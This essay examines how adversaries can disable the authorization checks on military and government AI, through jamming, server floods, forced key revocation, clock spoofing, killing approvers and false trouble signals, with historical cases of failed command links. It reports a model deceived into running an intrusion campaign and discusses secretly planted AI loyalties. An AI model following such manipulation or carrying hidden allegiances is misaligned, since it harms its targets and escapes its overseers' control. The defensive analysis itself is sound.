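# Denial-of-service attacks on the systems that authorize military and government AI

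## What does an AI system check before it acts, and who runs the check?

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, for example by flooding a server with traffic, jamming a radio link, or cutting a cable. The attacker does not have to steal from the system or take it over. If an army or ministry uses the system to approve what its AI may do, the attack can stop a force without damaging any of it. A drone that needs a valid order before it can fire cannot fire while the attack keeps valid orders from reaching it.

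The authorization infrastructure consists of the keys, credentials, servers, links and people that produce and verify such approvals. A credential is a signed, usually time-limited statement that its holder may do certain things. Armies had this kind of infrastructure long before AI, with radio codes and nuclear launch codes, and a tax office uses it whenever a clerk logs in. A human soldier or clerk does part of the check by judging whether an order is genuine and whether the person giving it has the authority to do so. When software takes over the job, someone has to build that judgment into hardware and code. Few AI systems with such a check are in military or government service in 2026, so most of the evidence on how it fails comes from radios, satellite terminals, nuclear weapons and civil identity systems.

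### The path of one request

Authentication means proving who sent an order or request. Authorization means deciding whether that sender is allowed to have the action carried out. A forged strike order fails authentication. If a captain sends a real order for a strike that only a general may approve, the order passes authentication but fails authorization.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives a reference design for making both checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published it. "Zero trust" means that every request needs its own approval, even if it comes from inside the organization's own network, because an intruder may already be there. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. The design is for civilian, unclassified systems, but the parts it names are also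 useful in national security systems. NIST's guidelines do not bind those systems unless the officials in charge of them agree.

A decision point approves or denies each request, and an enforcement point allows or blocks the action accordingly. Rose and colleagues compare the pair to airport security. Passengers are screened once and then mix freely at the gates, where the checkpoint cannot control what they do. They advise putting the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

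A hypothetical civil AI agent handles emergency payments after a flood. It reads claims, compares them with the population register and draws up batches of payments, but it cannot release money without the ministry's approval. The system that checks its requests uses components defined by NIST. The agent asks the payment gateway to pay a batch. The gateway is the enforcement point (NIST's "policy enforcement point"). It holds the batch and passes the request to the decision point, which has two parts.

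One half, the policy engine, makes the decision. It applies the ministry's rules to its records on the agent, current threats, and the machine the agent runs on, including whether that machine's software is up to date and has known vulnerabilities. In this example, it also checks whether the official on duty has approved the action. Then it logs a yes or a no. The other half, the policy administrator, carries out the decision by issuing a credential for this one session and instructing the gateway to open. If the policy engine later withdraws its approval, the policy administrator instructs the gateway to shut. All this traffic runs over a control channel separate from the one that carries the payments.

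In this sequence, the AI model only sends the request. Everything else is ordinary IT, which the ministry may run on its own premises or rent from a cloud company. If it rents, the company's servers and staff become part of the authorization infrastructure. An enemy can try to disable any component on the path, and Rose and colleagues list denial of service among the threats to their own design.

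### Signed orders, expiry and revocation

The gateway in a ministry can usually reach its decision point, but a weapon over a battlefield often cannot, so the weapon's check has to work differently.

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Suppose an AI model on board recognizes vehicles and steers, while a separate chip that the model cannot alter controls the arming circuit. The chip arms the warhead only if it holds a signed, time-limited order. Headquarters is the decision point and the chip is the enforcement point, though the chip also has to do some of the checking.

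This arrangement, also hypothetical, follows Burak Oktenli's proposal in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Oktenli wants the binding check outside the model because attackers can persuade a model, but not a chip that compares numbers. The essay's evidence is an intrusion campaign that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group convinced a capable model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack on roughly thirty organizations.

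The headquarters that issues strike orders holds a private key, which is a long secret number. Software uses the key and the text of the order to compute a second number, called a signature, and attaches it to the order. The chip in the munition holds the matching public key and uses it to test whether the signature matches both the key and the text. If even one digit of the coordinates is changed, the test fails. The public key cannot practically be used to forge signatures, so an enemy who captures a munition and reads out its chip still cannot issue orders.

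An enemy who steals the private key can sign orders that the chip will accept, because a valid signature proves that somebody used the key but not who. One protection is an expiry time. If an order is valid from 14:00 to 16:00 for vehicles inside a marked area, the chip refuses it at 16:01. The lack of expiry dates is a common weakness in civilian AI agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the security specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes companies that give agents long-lived access keys because that is the fastest way to start a trial. Such keys work for anyone who finds them, and they are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

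The other protection is revocation, which means cancelling a key or credential before it expires. Unlike expiry, revocation depends on a communication link, which may be down. The chip can check a signature without contacting anyone, and it can check whether a key has expired if it has a trustworthy clock, but it cannot detect that headquarters has cancelled a key unless someone sends it that information.

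Designers therefore face a tradeoff when they choose how long a credential lasts. A thief may be able to use a stolen credential for a month if it lasts that long, unless the revocation gets through. A sixty-second lifetime gives the thief very little, but an agent that stops receiving renewals then has at most a minute before it has no valid credential. Short lifetimes are good security practice, but they also reduce how long an attacker must keep a link down to leave an agent without a valid credential.

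When the enforcement point cannot get or verify an approval, it does whatever its designers chose in advance. A system that fails closed refuses the action, so the munition does not arm and the flooded households wait for their money. A system that fails open allows it, so the munition may strike without a verified order and the gateway pays whatever the agent has submitted. A degraded mode falls between the two, allowing only a limited set of actions, planned in advance, while verification is unavailable. The munition might keep watching and reporting but be unable to strike, and the gateway might pay each household a small fixed sum and hold the rest. Oktenli favors stopping by default, though this choice is contested.

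### Why approval should come from an office

Approval checks on government AI are partly meant to keep unauthorized people from using it, but the people who argue hardest for these checks are just as worried about misuse by the government itself.

Even dictators depend on others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from the research group Forethought, cites South Korea in 2024, where some military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and, in the group's view, probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If obedient AI replaces soldiers and officials, nobody remains to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Making the AI more reliable does not help, because an AI that reliably obeys someone staging a coup helps the coup succeed. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a longer Forethought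 report, adds the possibility of secret loyalties, in which someone inside an AI project plants a hidden allegiance in a few systems and an entire AI workforce derived from them inherits it. Safeguards trained into the model would do little against this, which is another reason to put the check outside the model.

The idea is therefore that approval should come from an office or institution, never from a particular person. The signing credential belongs to the post, so when a minister or general leaves, the institution revokes that person's credential and issues one to the successor, and the AI system stops accepting the former holder's orders. A system can also require signatures from more than one office. Forethought lists such "multi-party authorization" among the rules it would like to see for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much autonomous force any one human can command.

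A signature check replaces only part of what a soldier's conscience does. A soldier can refuse an order because of its content, but the check only confirms that the right office issued it, so an unlawful order from that office passes. Requiring a second office to sign restores some judgment, because someone there can refuse, provided they still read what they sign. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests from an agent learn to click "allow" by reflex.

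Requiring several signatures guards against a coup, but each added signature also gives an enemy one more thing to block. Suppose three offices must all sign, and each is reachable 95 percent of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are reachable at once only about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), even without an attack.

### What exists in 2026

NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 zero trust systems from commercially available products, but there is no agreed way to fit AI agents into this general architecture.

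NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering how agents identify themselves and how others authorize them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published the same month, consists largely of questions, including how an agent proves its authority to perform a specific action, how its keys should be issued, updated and revoked, and how a system can tie an agent's action to the human who approved it. The candidate answers are existing standards, such as OAuth, which issues tokens that carry permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. The paper covers only agents inside an enterprise, for tasks such as office work, security analysis and software deployment, and does not discuss weapons.

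The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session. Progress has been slow. In November, NIST's cybersecurity center, NCCoE, offered a summary of those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the page's term for AI), but was still soliciting more and described the project as "potential".

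*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a prototype gate between an AI agent and its tools that permits, denies or defers each action. The gate issues a signed approval for each action it permits, valid only for that action, and the tool rejects any request without one. The median decision took about 2.2 milliseconds. In 200 trials with a timeout or a kill switch, the gate failed closed, denying or deferring the action every time. But Fatmi ran every test on a single workstation with no remote decision point, so the results don't show how the gate would perform on a network under attack.

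In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) presents a design for that situation. The enforcement point sits in a protected area of the processor, shielded from the machine's other software, and confirms its rules at fixed intervals, every 60 seconds in the paper's hospital example. If a partition (a break that leaves parts of a network working but unable to reach each other) lasts longer than the interval, the agent halts. Sharma explicitly accepts this loss of availability. An automated check of a small mathematical model of the design found no path to a forbidden action across 324 distinct states. The design has not yet run on production hardware.

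Weapons policy deals more with people than with cryptographic keys. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it has separate rules for weapons that lose their communications link. Oktenli objects that it states a requirement "without supplying a mechanism". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets to a human, although such software shapes the decision before the human sees it. The munition's chip would accept a badly chosen target if the signature was valid.

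The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which fits the idea of authority that passes from one officeholder to the next. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Any approval server has to meet this requirement, as does the weapon it serves.

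Congress may write some of this into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision, then still a proposal, to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A statute would be harder to undo than the directive, which Forethought notes the department could rescind at any time.

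## How can an adversary stop the check from working?

A system that fails closed does nothing if an order never arrives or if the enforcement point no longer accepts it. An adversary can cause either failure without forging a signature or taking control of the AI model. At least six methods can do this, and they differ a good deal in how many units they stop. Suppose that the loitering munition and the ministry's payments agent both fail closed.

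| Attack | Which units stop | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or jam the link | Those behind the broken link | When the link returns |
| Overload or destroy the decision point | All that depend on it | When the flood stops or someone rebuilds the site |
| Cast doubt on a key | All that rely on the key | When a new key has reached every unit |
| Outlast credentials or disturb clocks | Those cut off, or those near a false time signal | When units get fresh credentials or the right time |
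| Kill or isolate the approvers | All that need their approval | When a successor can sign |
| Supply signs of trouble | One unit, or all that share a source of evidence | When the system or its operators restore the permissions |

### Cutting or jamming the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. On a wired network, the attacker cuts a cable or diverts the traffic. The munition's chip then receives nothing and cannot detect whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, a broken antenna or a headquarters with no orders to send. The payments gateway sends its request to the decision point and receives no reply before the time limit runs out.

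The harm this does depends on which authorizations the unit already holds. The chip checks signatures on its own, so a munition that took off with an order valid from 14:00 to 16:00 can still arm at 15:00 under heavy jamming. A munition still waiting for its order cannot arm. If the enemy vehicles have left the marked area, headquarters cannot send a new order. The payments gateway needs approval for every batch, so it stops at the first batch after the attack begins.

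The effect ends soon after the link returns. To prolong it, a jammer has to stay within range and keep transmitting, which lets the defender locate and attack it. Directional antennas and frequency hopping don't rule out jamming, but they force the jammer to use more power or come closer. *Overview on Security Approaches in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2015), a survey that covers radio networks between road vehicles, overstates this slightly when it says there are no purely technical means of defending a wireless system against jamming.

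An attacker can also choose how much of an organization to cut off. Rose and colleagues note that blocking traffic from one branch office or one remote employee affects only that office or employee. They also describe a failure in which the policy engine approves a request but the policy administrator cannot reach the resource to open the path. At the ministry, the log would then show an approved batch even though no money had moved. Because approvals travel over their own control channel, an attacker can block that channel and leave the rest of the network alone. Claims would keep coming in and the agent would keep drawing up batches, so the first visible symptom may be a growing queue at the gateway.

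### Overloading or destroying the decision point

An attacker who blocks access to the decision point can disrupt the whole organization. Rose and colleagues recommend hosting the decision and enforcement components in a well-secured cloud or replicating them in several places, but acknowledge that this "mitigates the risk but does not eliminate it". Their example is Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted service for millions of internet users by flooding targets with traffic. They also warn that a hosting company could accidentally take the decision point offline, so one operational error could stop an entire organization.

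Google had an accident of this kind on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, which checks requests against the company's policies. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, a policy entry with blank fields made the service crash repeatedly. The entry had spread around the world within seconds, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted. Running many copies of a service protects it against the loss of a building, but the copies will still fail together if they all accept the same bad data. To cause such a failure on purpose, an attacker would need permission to write policies, as an insider or someone with a stolen administrator's password would have. Rose and colleagues list unapproved changes by administrators as a separate threat.

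Outages caused by physical destruction can last much longer. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies guard against the loss of a building with "availability zones", separate data centers in one region that back each other up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

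Six months later, AWS still could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed even its multi-zone services to withstand. The strikes are good evidence of how long a bombed site stays down. They are weaker evidence of how a military approval server would fare, because these were commercial data centers and an army can spread copies of its server over several countries or put them on vehicles. But every copy that can sign orders needs a private key, so each one gives a thief another place to steal a key from.

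To flood a decision point with requests, an adversary needs many hijacked machines that can reach it, which is a reason to keep the decision point off the public internet. If a flood succeeds at the ministry, all the agents that share the decision point stop, including those that have nothing to do with the flood. A physical strike requires weapons and the target's location. If headquarters loses its only signing server, every munition still waiting for an order is useless, but those already in the air with valid orders can attack until the orders expire.

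An intruder inside the decision point can block an agent in a way that is harder to notice. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes a compromised component that falsely denies an agent's legitimate requests. Because the agent gets an ordinary refusal instead of a timeout, its operators may search their own rules for a mistake before they suspect an attack.

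### Making the defender cancel its own keys

The enemy can make the headquarters' private key useless without stealing it. Headquarters only has to believe that the key may have leaked, perhaps because genuine documents from the same network have appeared online. It must then either keep using a key that the enemy may hold or revoke it. If it revokes the key, every chip that receives the revocation stops accepting orders signed with it. Headquarters then cannot send that chip valid orders until the chip receives a new public key over a channel it still trusts.

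The web has the same problem. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for websites, has signed the site's key. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) deals with authorities that are "too big to be revoked" because revoking one would cut off the many sites that depend on it. The paper lists causing this collateral damage, and so making many websites unavailable, among an attacker's possible goals. PKISN relies on logs or audits to reveal misuse of an authority's key, and an army would want something similar. If headquarters records every order it signs, a validly signed order that is missing from the record shows that someone has stolen the key. Even if no such order appears, the key may have been stolen, because the thief may be saving it for later.

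A bluff takes little effort, but it has to be credible. How many units it stops depends on how many rely on the same key. Each munition holds only the public key, so the capture of one gives headquarters no reason to revoke anything. If all the munitions shared one secret key, losing one would put the rest in doubt. At the ministry, resolving doubt about one agent's credential may not take long, because the policy administrator can issue another. But if the key behind all the ministry's credentials is in doubt, every agent and clerk has to stop until staff have replaced the credentials. Some civil identity systems have had to do this.

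Replacing a key may be quick on a server but slow in a depot, where technicians have to load the new key into each weapon. The enemy can delay replacement further by jamming the link that carries the new keys. A munition already out of contact never receives the revocation and keeps accepting the suspect key, so a forced revocation first disables the units with the best communications.

Attackers can also target the revocation process. *V'CER* (2022), a scheme for checking certificates in networks of constrained devices, considers an attacker who sends a device false repair data so that the device can no longer prove its own certificate is valid. This attack works on one device at a time. *Overview on Security Approaches in Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes a broader attack, in which the attacker creates many identities and then reports them as malicious until the revocation list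 is too long or too demanding to process. This affects every unit that needs the list, even though the defender has not revoked any genuine keys.

### Outlasting credentials and disturbing clocks

Suppose a unit's credential has *r* minutes left when the link fails, and the link stays down for *D* minutes. If *D* is larger than *r*, the unit halts for *D* − *r* minutes, plus the time it takes to renew the credential. A ten-minute interruption has no effect on a munition whose order has an hour left, unless headquarters needs to change the order. An agent with a sixty-second credential halts for at least nine of the ten minutes.

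Sharma analyzes this case for EHV, whose agents halt if they cannot reconfirm their rules on schedule, which is every 60 seconds in the hospital example. Sharma explains the halt by the CAP theorem, under which a distributed system cannot stay both consistent and available during a partition. The paper calls the halt an "availability attack surface" because anyone who can sustain a partition, for example by jamming or by corrupting the address lookup for the confirming server, can halt all the agents in the affected zone. Backup routes and servers in other regions reduce this risk but, according to Sharma, do not eliminate it.

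Some of Sharma's premises fit a hospital better than a war. The design assumes that partitions eventually end, but an enemy will try to prolong them. Its threat table also rates the remaining risk from a long partition as low. That rating makes sense if the danger is that an agent will act on outdated rules, but not if the danger is that all of a force's agents will stop.

A longer interval would make the attack harder, but it would also let more actions follow an outdated rule. Sharma's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. The hospital's agents together take 500,000 actions an hour, so up to about 8,200 actions can follow an outdated rule before the next confirmation. With a ten-minute interval, the attacker would have to keep the network partitioned ten times as long, but up to about 83,000 actions could follow the outdated rule. EHV is a design with no field record, so nobody knows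 how often ordinary network trouble or an attack would trip the 60-second limit.

The attacker can also shift the system's clock instead of attacking the link. Satellite navigation signals carry the time as well as the position, so false signals can change a receiver's clock. Ken Munro, founder of the security firm Pen Test Partners, described an airliner that lost access to its encrypted communications after its clocks jumped forward by years. The plane was grounded for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand, according to The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024). This is one expert's account of a single incident, and he named neither the airline nor the aircraft.

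If the munition's chip takes its time from satellites, a false signal that moves its clock forward two hours makes any two-hour order look expired. The signal can affect every receiver within range, and the damage continues after the signal stops unless the clocks correct themselves. The ministry's gateway is a harder target because a server in a building can compare several time sources. EHV avoids part of the problem by ordering rule updates with "vector clocks", counters that record which update followed which. It still has to measure sixty seconds, but a protected timer inside the machine could do that without an outside signal.

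### Removing the people who approve

The check fails if nobody is there to approve, even when all the equipment is working. If only one general may authorize strikes, the enemy can kill the general or cut off the general's bunker. The servers at headquarters stay up but have nothing to sign, so munitions that depend on that general's approval receive no orders. EHV also passes difficult cases to a human, and an agent that escalates a case when nobody is available has to wait.

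To kill an approver, an attacker needs a weapon and the person's location. States at war do this, as the killing of Iran's leaders showed. Isolating the approver can be easier. The flood itself may put the ministry's duty official out of reach, or an attacker may file so many odd but plausible claims that the agent sends the official more approval requests than one person can review, with the genuine ones mixed in.

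The stoppage lasts until a successor can sign. Because the credential belongs to the office, the institution can issue a new one, but the person with the power to issue it may have been in the same building. The earlier estimate of an 86 percent chance of reaching all three offices, each available 95 percent of the time, assumed independent outages, but one strike on a shared headquarters removes all three. If any two of the three may sign, the chance of reaching enough offices rises to about 99.3 percent (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05), but this also assumes independent outages.

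### Supplying signs of trouble

If a decision point weighs evidence about threats and machine health, an attacker can exploit the defender's caution. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines an authority-denial attack as one where apparently adverse evidence triggers repeated cuts in an agent's authority and cancels its pending actions. The attacker gains no permissions and may never interact with the agent.

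Shajari's own design, ACCA, has this weakness. The person or organization behind an agent sets a ceiling on what it may do. Below that ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on evidence such as test results and monitor readings, which counts only while it applies to present conditions. In one example, a trading agent got its authority from tests that assumed calm markets. When volatility passes a set limit, the tests no longer apply, and although the agent itself has not changed, the system moves it from live trading to simulated orders under $1,000 with human approval.

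Each approval in ACCA carries a version number. When the agent's authority changes, the number goes up, and the enforcement point rejects any action approved under the old one. The prototype keeps a single number for all of an agent's permissions, so a change to one permission invalidates every action in the queue, including unrelated ones. An attacker who can repeatedly cause small changes may therefore stop far more work than the changes themselves forbid.

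Shajari proposes that the system seek corroboration, cut permissions only for the tasks the evidence concerns, and set thresholds for stronger responses. Restoring a permission should take more evidence than keeping it would have (hysteresis), and recovery should leave an audit trail. These measures should not delay the response to a confirmed failure of cryptographic integrity, which may justify an immediate cut. ACCA is a design with a prototype for simulated trading and has not been fielded. Shajari has not tested these remedies against an attacker or measured how much legitimate work misleading evidence would disrupt.

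*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives figures from tests of a different system that supervises AI agents. Only its high-risk operations, 18 percent of the total, failed closed. Forged evidence reduced availability by 8.2 percent and missing evidence by 11.5 percent, so suppressing reports did more damage than faking them. If these percentages refer to all operations, the forgeries stopped nearly half of the high-risk ones. When the system failed open, it lost no availability, but the share of forgeries that got past it rose from 1.3 to 18.4 percent.

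Jamming can itself make the munition lose its permission to engage. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a weapon that gives up this permission when its link drops, its navigation becomes unreliable or decoys confuse its sensors. Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows this will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full authority "converts uncertainty into permission". That is a good argument for cutting the permission, but the enemy is still safe from this weapon within the jammed area unless the weapon keeps some of its permissions.

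An adversary can also jam in pulses, which Oktenli notes may take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. If permissions return at the first clean signal, the weapon repeatedly loses and regains permission to fire, and the enemy influences when it may do so. Oktenli therefore wants permissions to return slowly. But slow recovery also helps the jammer. If the weapon needs ten minutes of clean evidence, one short disturbance in every ten minutes keeps it disarmed.

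The payments agent may be even easier to attack, because the public supplies its evidence. An attacker with little more than access to the claim form could file a few hundred claims that look like organized fraud, which could lead the policy engine to suspend automatic payment. That attack would stop only one agent, but a false report of a vulnerability in software that all the ministry's agents run could make all their machines fail the health check at once.

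## What happened in past wars when keys, codes and command links failed?

The best evidence on how armed forces behave without a working check comes from failures of radios, satellite modems and aircraft transponders. Some troops who lost a secure link or a valid code stopped and waited (paralysis), while others carried on without the safeguard (bypass). A few attacked friendly units that could not prove their identity. The enemy did not cause most of these failures but often benefited from them.

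### NESTOR in Vietnam

NESTOR was a family of American voice encryption sets: the KY-8 for ground stations, the KY-28 for aircraft and the KY-38 for soldiers to carry on their backs. Each set scrambled speech with a key, and only a set holding the same key could unscramble it, which kept the enemy from listening. Nobody without the key could join the conversation, so it also gave a rough check on who was speaking, but it could not show whether the speaker had the authority to give an order.

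The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government, ran a crash program to field 17,000 of the aircraft and backpack sets and paid a $3 million bonus for quick delivery. Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a series of once-secret lectures for NSA newcomers, puts the total inventory at more than 30,000 sets and estimates that troops were using only about one in ten in 1970.

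Pilots' most memorable complaint was about the delay. After pressing the button to talk, a pilot had to wait up to three-fifths of a second while the two sets synchronized. Most pilots in a survey judged the wait to be about three seconds, a long time when warning a wingman of an enemy fighter. Under a policy they called "feet wet-feet dry," carrier pilots used encryption over the sea and switched to unencrypted speech once they crossed the coast into enemy territory.

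Users also said that NESTOR shortened the range of their radios. NSA tested this at home more than once and found no loss, but its engineers later went to Vietnam and reported a loss of 10 percent or more. The home tests had used radios tuned precisely to the encryption sets, and mechanics in the field had neither the instruments nor the training to tune them that way.

The security rules also made secure communication harder. Because the enemy could easily capture a key in Vietnam, NSA limited how many holders could share one, at first to about 250 and later to 400. The limit contained the damage from a lost key, but it divided the country into many separate networks, and users on different networks could not talk to each other in cipher. NSA eventually tolerated a single country-wide network for aircraft because they might turn up anywhere.

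Being unable to reach every station in cipher seems to have mattered more than the delay. In a questionnaire given to about 800 people with some experience of secure voice sets, 223 picked the inability to reach every station they wanted in cipher as a disadvantage, 115 picked lost synchronization and only 46 picked the delay. Even in the Air Force, 101 people picked the inability to reach every station and 30 picked the delay.

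Many units had no working encryption set. Different organizations bought the sets, bought the radios and made the cables that connected them, and the cables ran short as a result. Planners in Vietnam asked the Pacific command to fix the shortage, and the Pacific command asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but nobody ever solved it. The Navy fitted sets into nearly all its carrier fighters, in one case inside the nose-gear housing. The Air Force chose an elaborate modification that took years, and when a modified aircraft went home for maintenance, its replacement often had no set. Boak believes most Marines chose to carry ammunition instead of the backpack model, which weighed about 54 pounds with its radio and batteries.

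Troops sometimes abandon a safeguard that hampers them too much in combat, as the carrier pilots and the Marines did, so a strict rule can become a loose one in practice. Soldiers without cables, however, never had the choice, and some units kept using NESTOR despite the delay. Signals intelligence units used it heavily almost from the start, because they had trained with it and believed their traffic needed protection. The admiral commanding naval forces in Vietnam told his pilots that he would ground them if they did not use it. "Some didn't, and he did," Boak writes, and by late in the war most of the Navy's in-country forces were using the sets.

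Users' explanations were not always reliable either. People kept telling NSA that troops left the sets behind because they feared that losing classified equipment would ruin their careers. American forces lost 1,001 sets in the war, but investigators NSA sent to a hundred locations found no sign that anyone had been disciplined for it. Of those surveyed, 58.5 percent said secure voice improved their unit's operations and 22 percent said it interfered with them, although Air Force opinion divided almost evenly. Boak concludes that equipment succeeds if its users see a need for it and it works reasonably well without getting in their way. Based on the admiral's evidence, I would add enforcement to those conditions.

 

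Troops who bypassed encryption risked exposing their plans. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), another NSA history, reproduces an intercepted conversation in which Americans gave the coordinates of a coming B-52 strike in plain English, up to two and a half hours ahead. The enemy also impersonated Americans. At the Da Nang air base, attackers killed a guard, picked up his telephone and announced in English that the far end of the base was under attack. Nobody asked the caller to authenticate himself. The guards ran to the far end, and the real attack did about $15 million of damage. On another occasion, the Viet Cong used the correct call signs and frequencies to guide helicopters full of troops into a trap. NESTOR would not have protected the guard's telephone, but a spoken challenge and reply might have.

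Losses of reconnaissance drones, which cost about $500,000 each, give the clearest measure of how much encryption helped. By late 1966 only about half the drones were returning from North Vietnam. American investigators found that a voice link protected by a weak code was carrying the flight plans, sometimes a week in advance. Losses dropped the day after stronger encryption replaced the code, rose again some months later, and fell permanently once the Americans had changed the call signs and put NESTOR aboard. The enemy had shot down two or three drones a week at the worst point, but only one or two a year by the end. Boak cautions that more maneuverable drones and better jamming of enemy radar also contributed.

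NESTOR users could switch to unencrypted speech, but a crew using the munition described earlier could not turn off its chip's check in mid-battle, even if they found it intolerable. The people who write the rules would instead face pressure to loosen them, as NSA did when it raised its limit on shared keys. They might respond by issuing longer-lasting orders or adding an override switch.

### Grenada, 1983

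On 25 October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada after a coup, with nearly 8,000 troops from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. They won within nine days, but had trouble communicating with each other. Cole (1997), in *Operation Urgent Fury*, the Joint Chiefs' official history, attributes this to haste and secrecy. The mission suddenly changed from an evacuation to an invasion, and communications planners did not have time to give every unit the same codes, security procedures and operating instructions.

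Navy radios also could not communicate with the Army's Vinson encrypted sets. Haulman, in *Crisis in Grenada*, an Air Force history, likewise blames incompatible radios and procedures for poor communication among ground, air and sea forces. These problems caused local and temporary paralysis. Some soldiers could see warships offshore but could not ask them to fire, so they held up their operations until Air Force gunships or Army helicopters arrived from farther away.

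The paratroopers' radiomen then worked around the problem by sending requests for naval gunfire to Fort Bragg in North Carolina, which relayed them by satellite to ships off Grenada. This was safer than plain speech because the requests stayed inside military channels, but it was slow and depended on a base in another country.

On 27 October 1983, during the US invasion of Grenada, a missing set of operating instructions contributed to an American air strike on American troops. Snipers fired on a battalion near the village of Frequente, and a liaison team called in Navy A-7 jets. The team could talk to the aircraft and described the target carefully, but it lacked the instructions it needed to clear the strike with the fire support staff of the nearby Army brigade. The strike went ahead without clearance, so in the terms used for AI systems, the check failed open. The jets hit the brigade's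 command post, wounding seventeen soldiers, one of whom later died. Clearance might not have prevented the accident, because the pilot made several dry runs that looked correct before straying on the live one, but it would at least have warned the team that a headquarters was close to the target.

The best-known story from Grenada is that a soldier who could not get through by radio used a payphone to call for fire support. We Are The Mighty's *That time a soldier used a payphone to call in artillery support* describes a long-distance call on a credit card, but acknowledges that nobody seems to know for certain who made it. In the Navy SEAL Museum's *Navy SEALs in Grenada Operation URGENT FURY*, Navy commandos besieged in the governor-general's residence had left their satellite set on a helicopter, and their only radio ran out of battery, so they used the house's landline to ask for support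 from an Air Force gunship. Cole's account of the siege credits Navy and Marine aircraft, which the task force commander ordered in. If the museum's version is right, the call had little to do with incompatible radios.

To protect the invasion plan, the planners kept it secret even from the people who could have distributed the codes. Similar secrecy could leave a munition added to an operation at short notice without its headquarters' public key.

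### Russian radios and phones, 2022

Secrecy also hampered the Russian forces that invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Many units learned that they were going to war only hours before they crossed the border. Russia had modern encrypted radios, but many of its troops talked on open frequencies, some on cheap civilian handsets. Amateur listeners recorded the conversations and posted them online, and Ukrainians broke into the channels to disrupt them.

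Russian soldiers who lacked radios also used mobile phones. Ukrainian operators barred Russian numbers from their networks, so the soldiers took phones from civilians. Ukraine's security service could then listen to their calls, because Ukrainian companies ran the networks.

Russia also appears to have cut off some of its own secure phones. Christo Grozev, then of the investigative group Bellingcat, described an intercepted call in March 2022 in which an intelligence officer near Kharkiv reported a general's death over an ordinary phone line because the officer's encrypted phone system, Era, was not working. Grozev said Era needed a 3G or 4G network and Russian forces had destroyed many of the local towers. Whether the general died is disputed.

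The harm this did is hard to separate from Russia's other troubles. Russia's defense ministry blamed soldiers' mobile phones for a Ukrainian rocket strike on a barracks in Makiivka in the first minutes of 2023, which by its own count killed 89 people. Russian critics replied that commanders were shifting the blame for housing so many men in one building. The recordings are also a skewed sample, because listeners could understand only the traffic that Russia had failed to encrypt. They show that bypass was common, but not how many units kept to secure radios.

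### The attack on Viasat's modems

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers across Europe to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The European Union, Britain and the United States later attributed the attack to Russia. This is the only case here in which an enemy deliberately broke the communications equipment.

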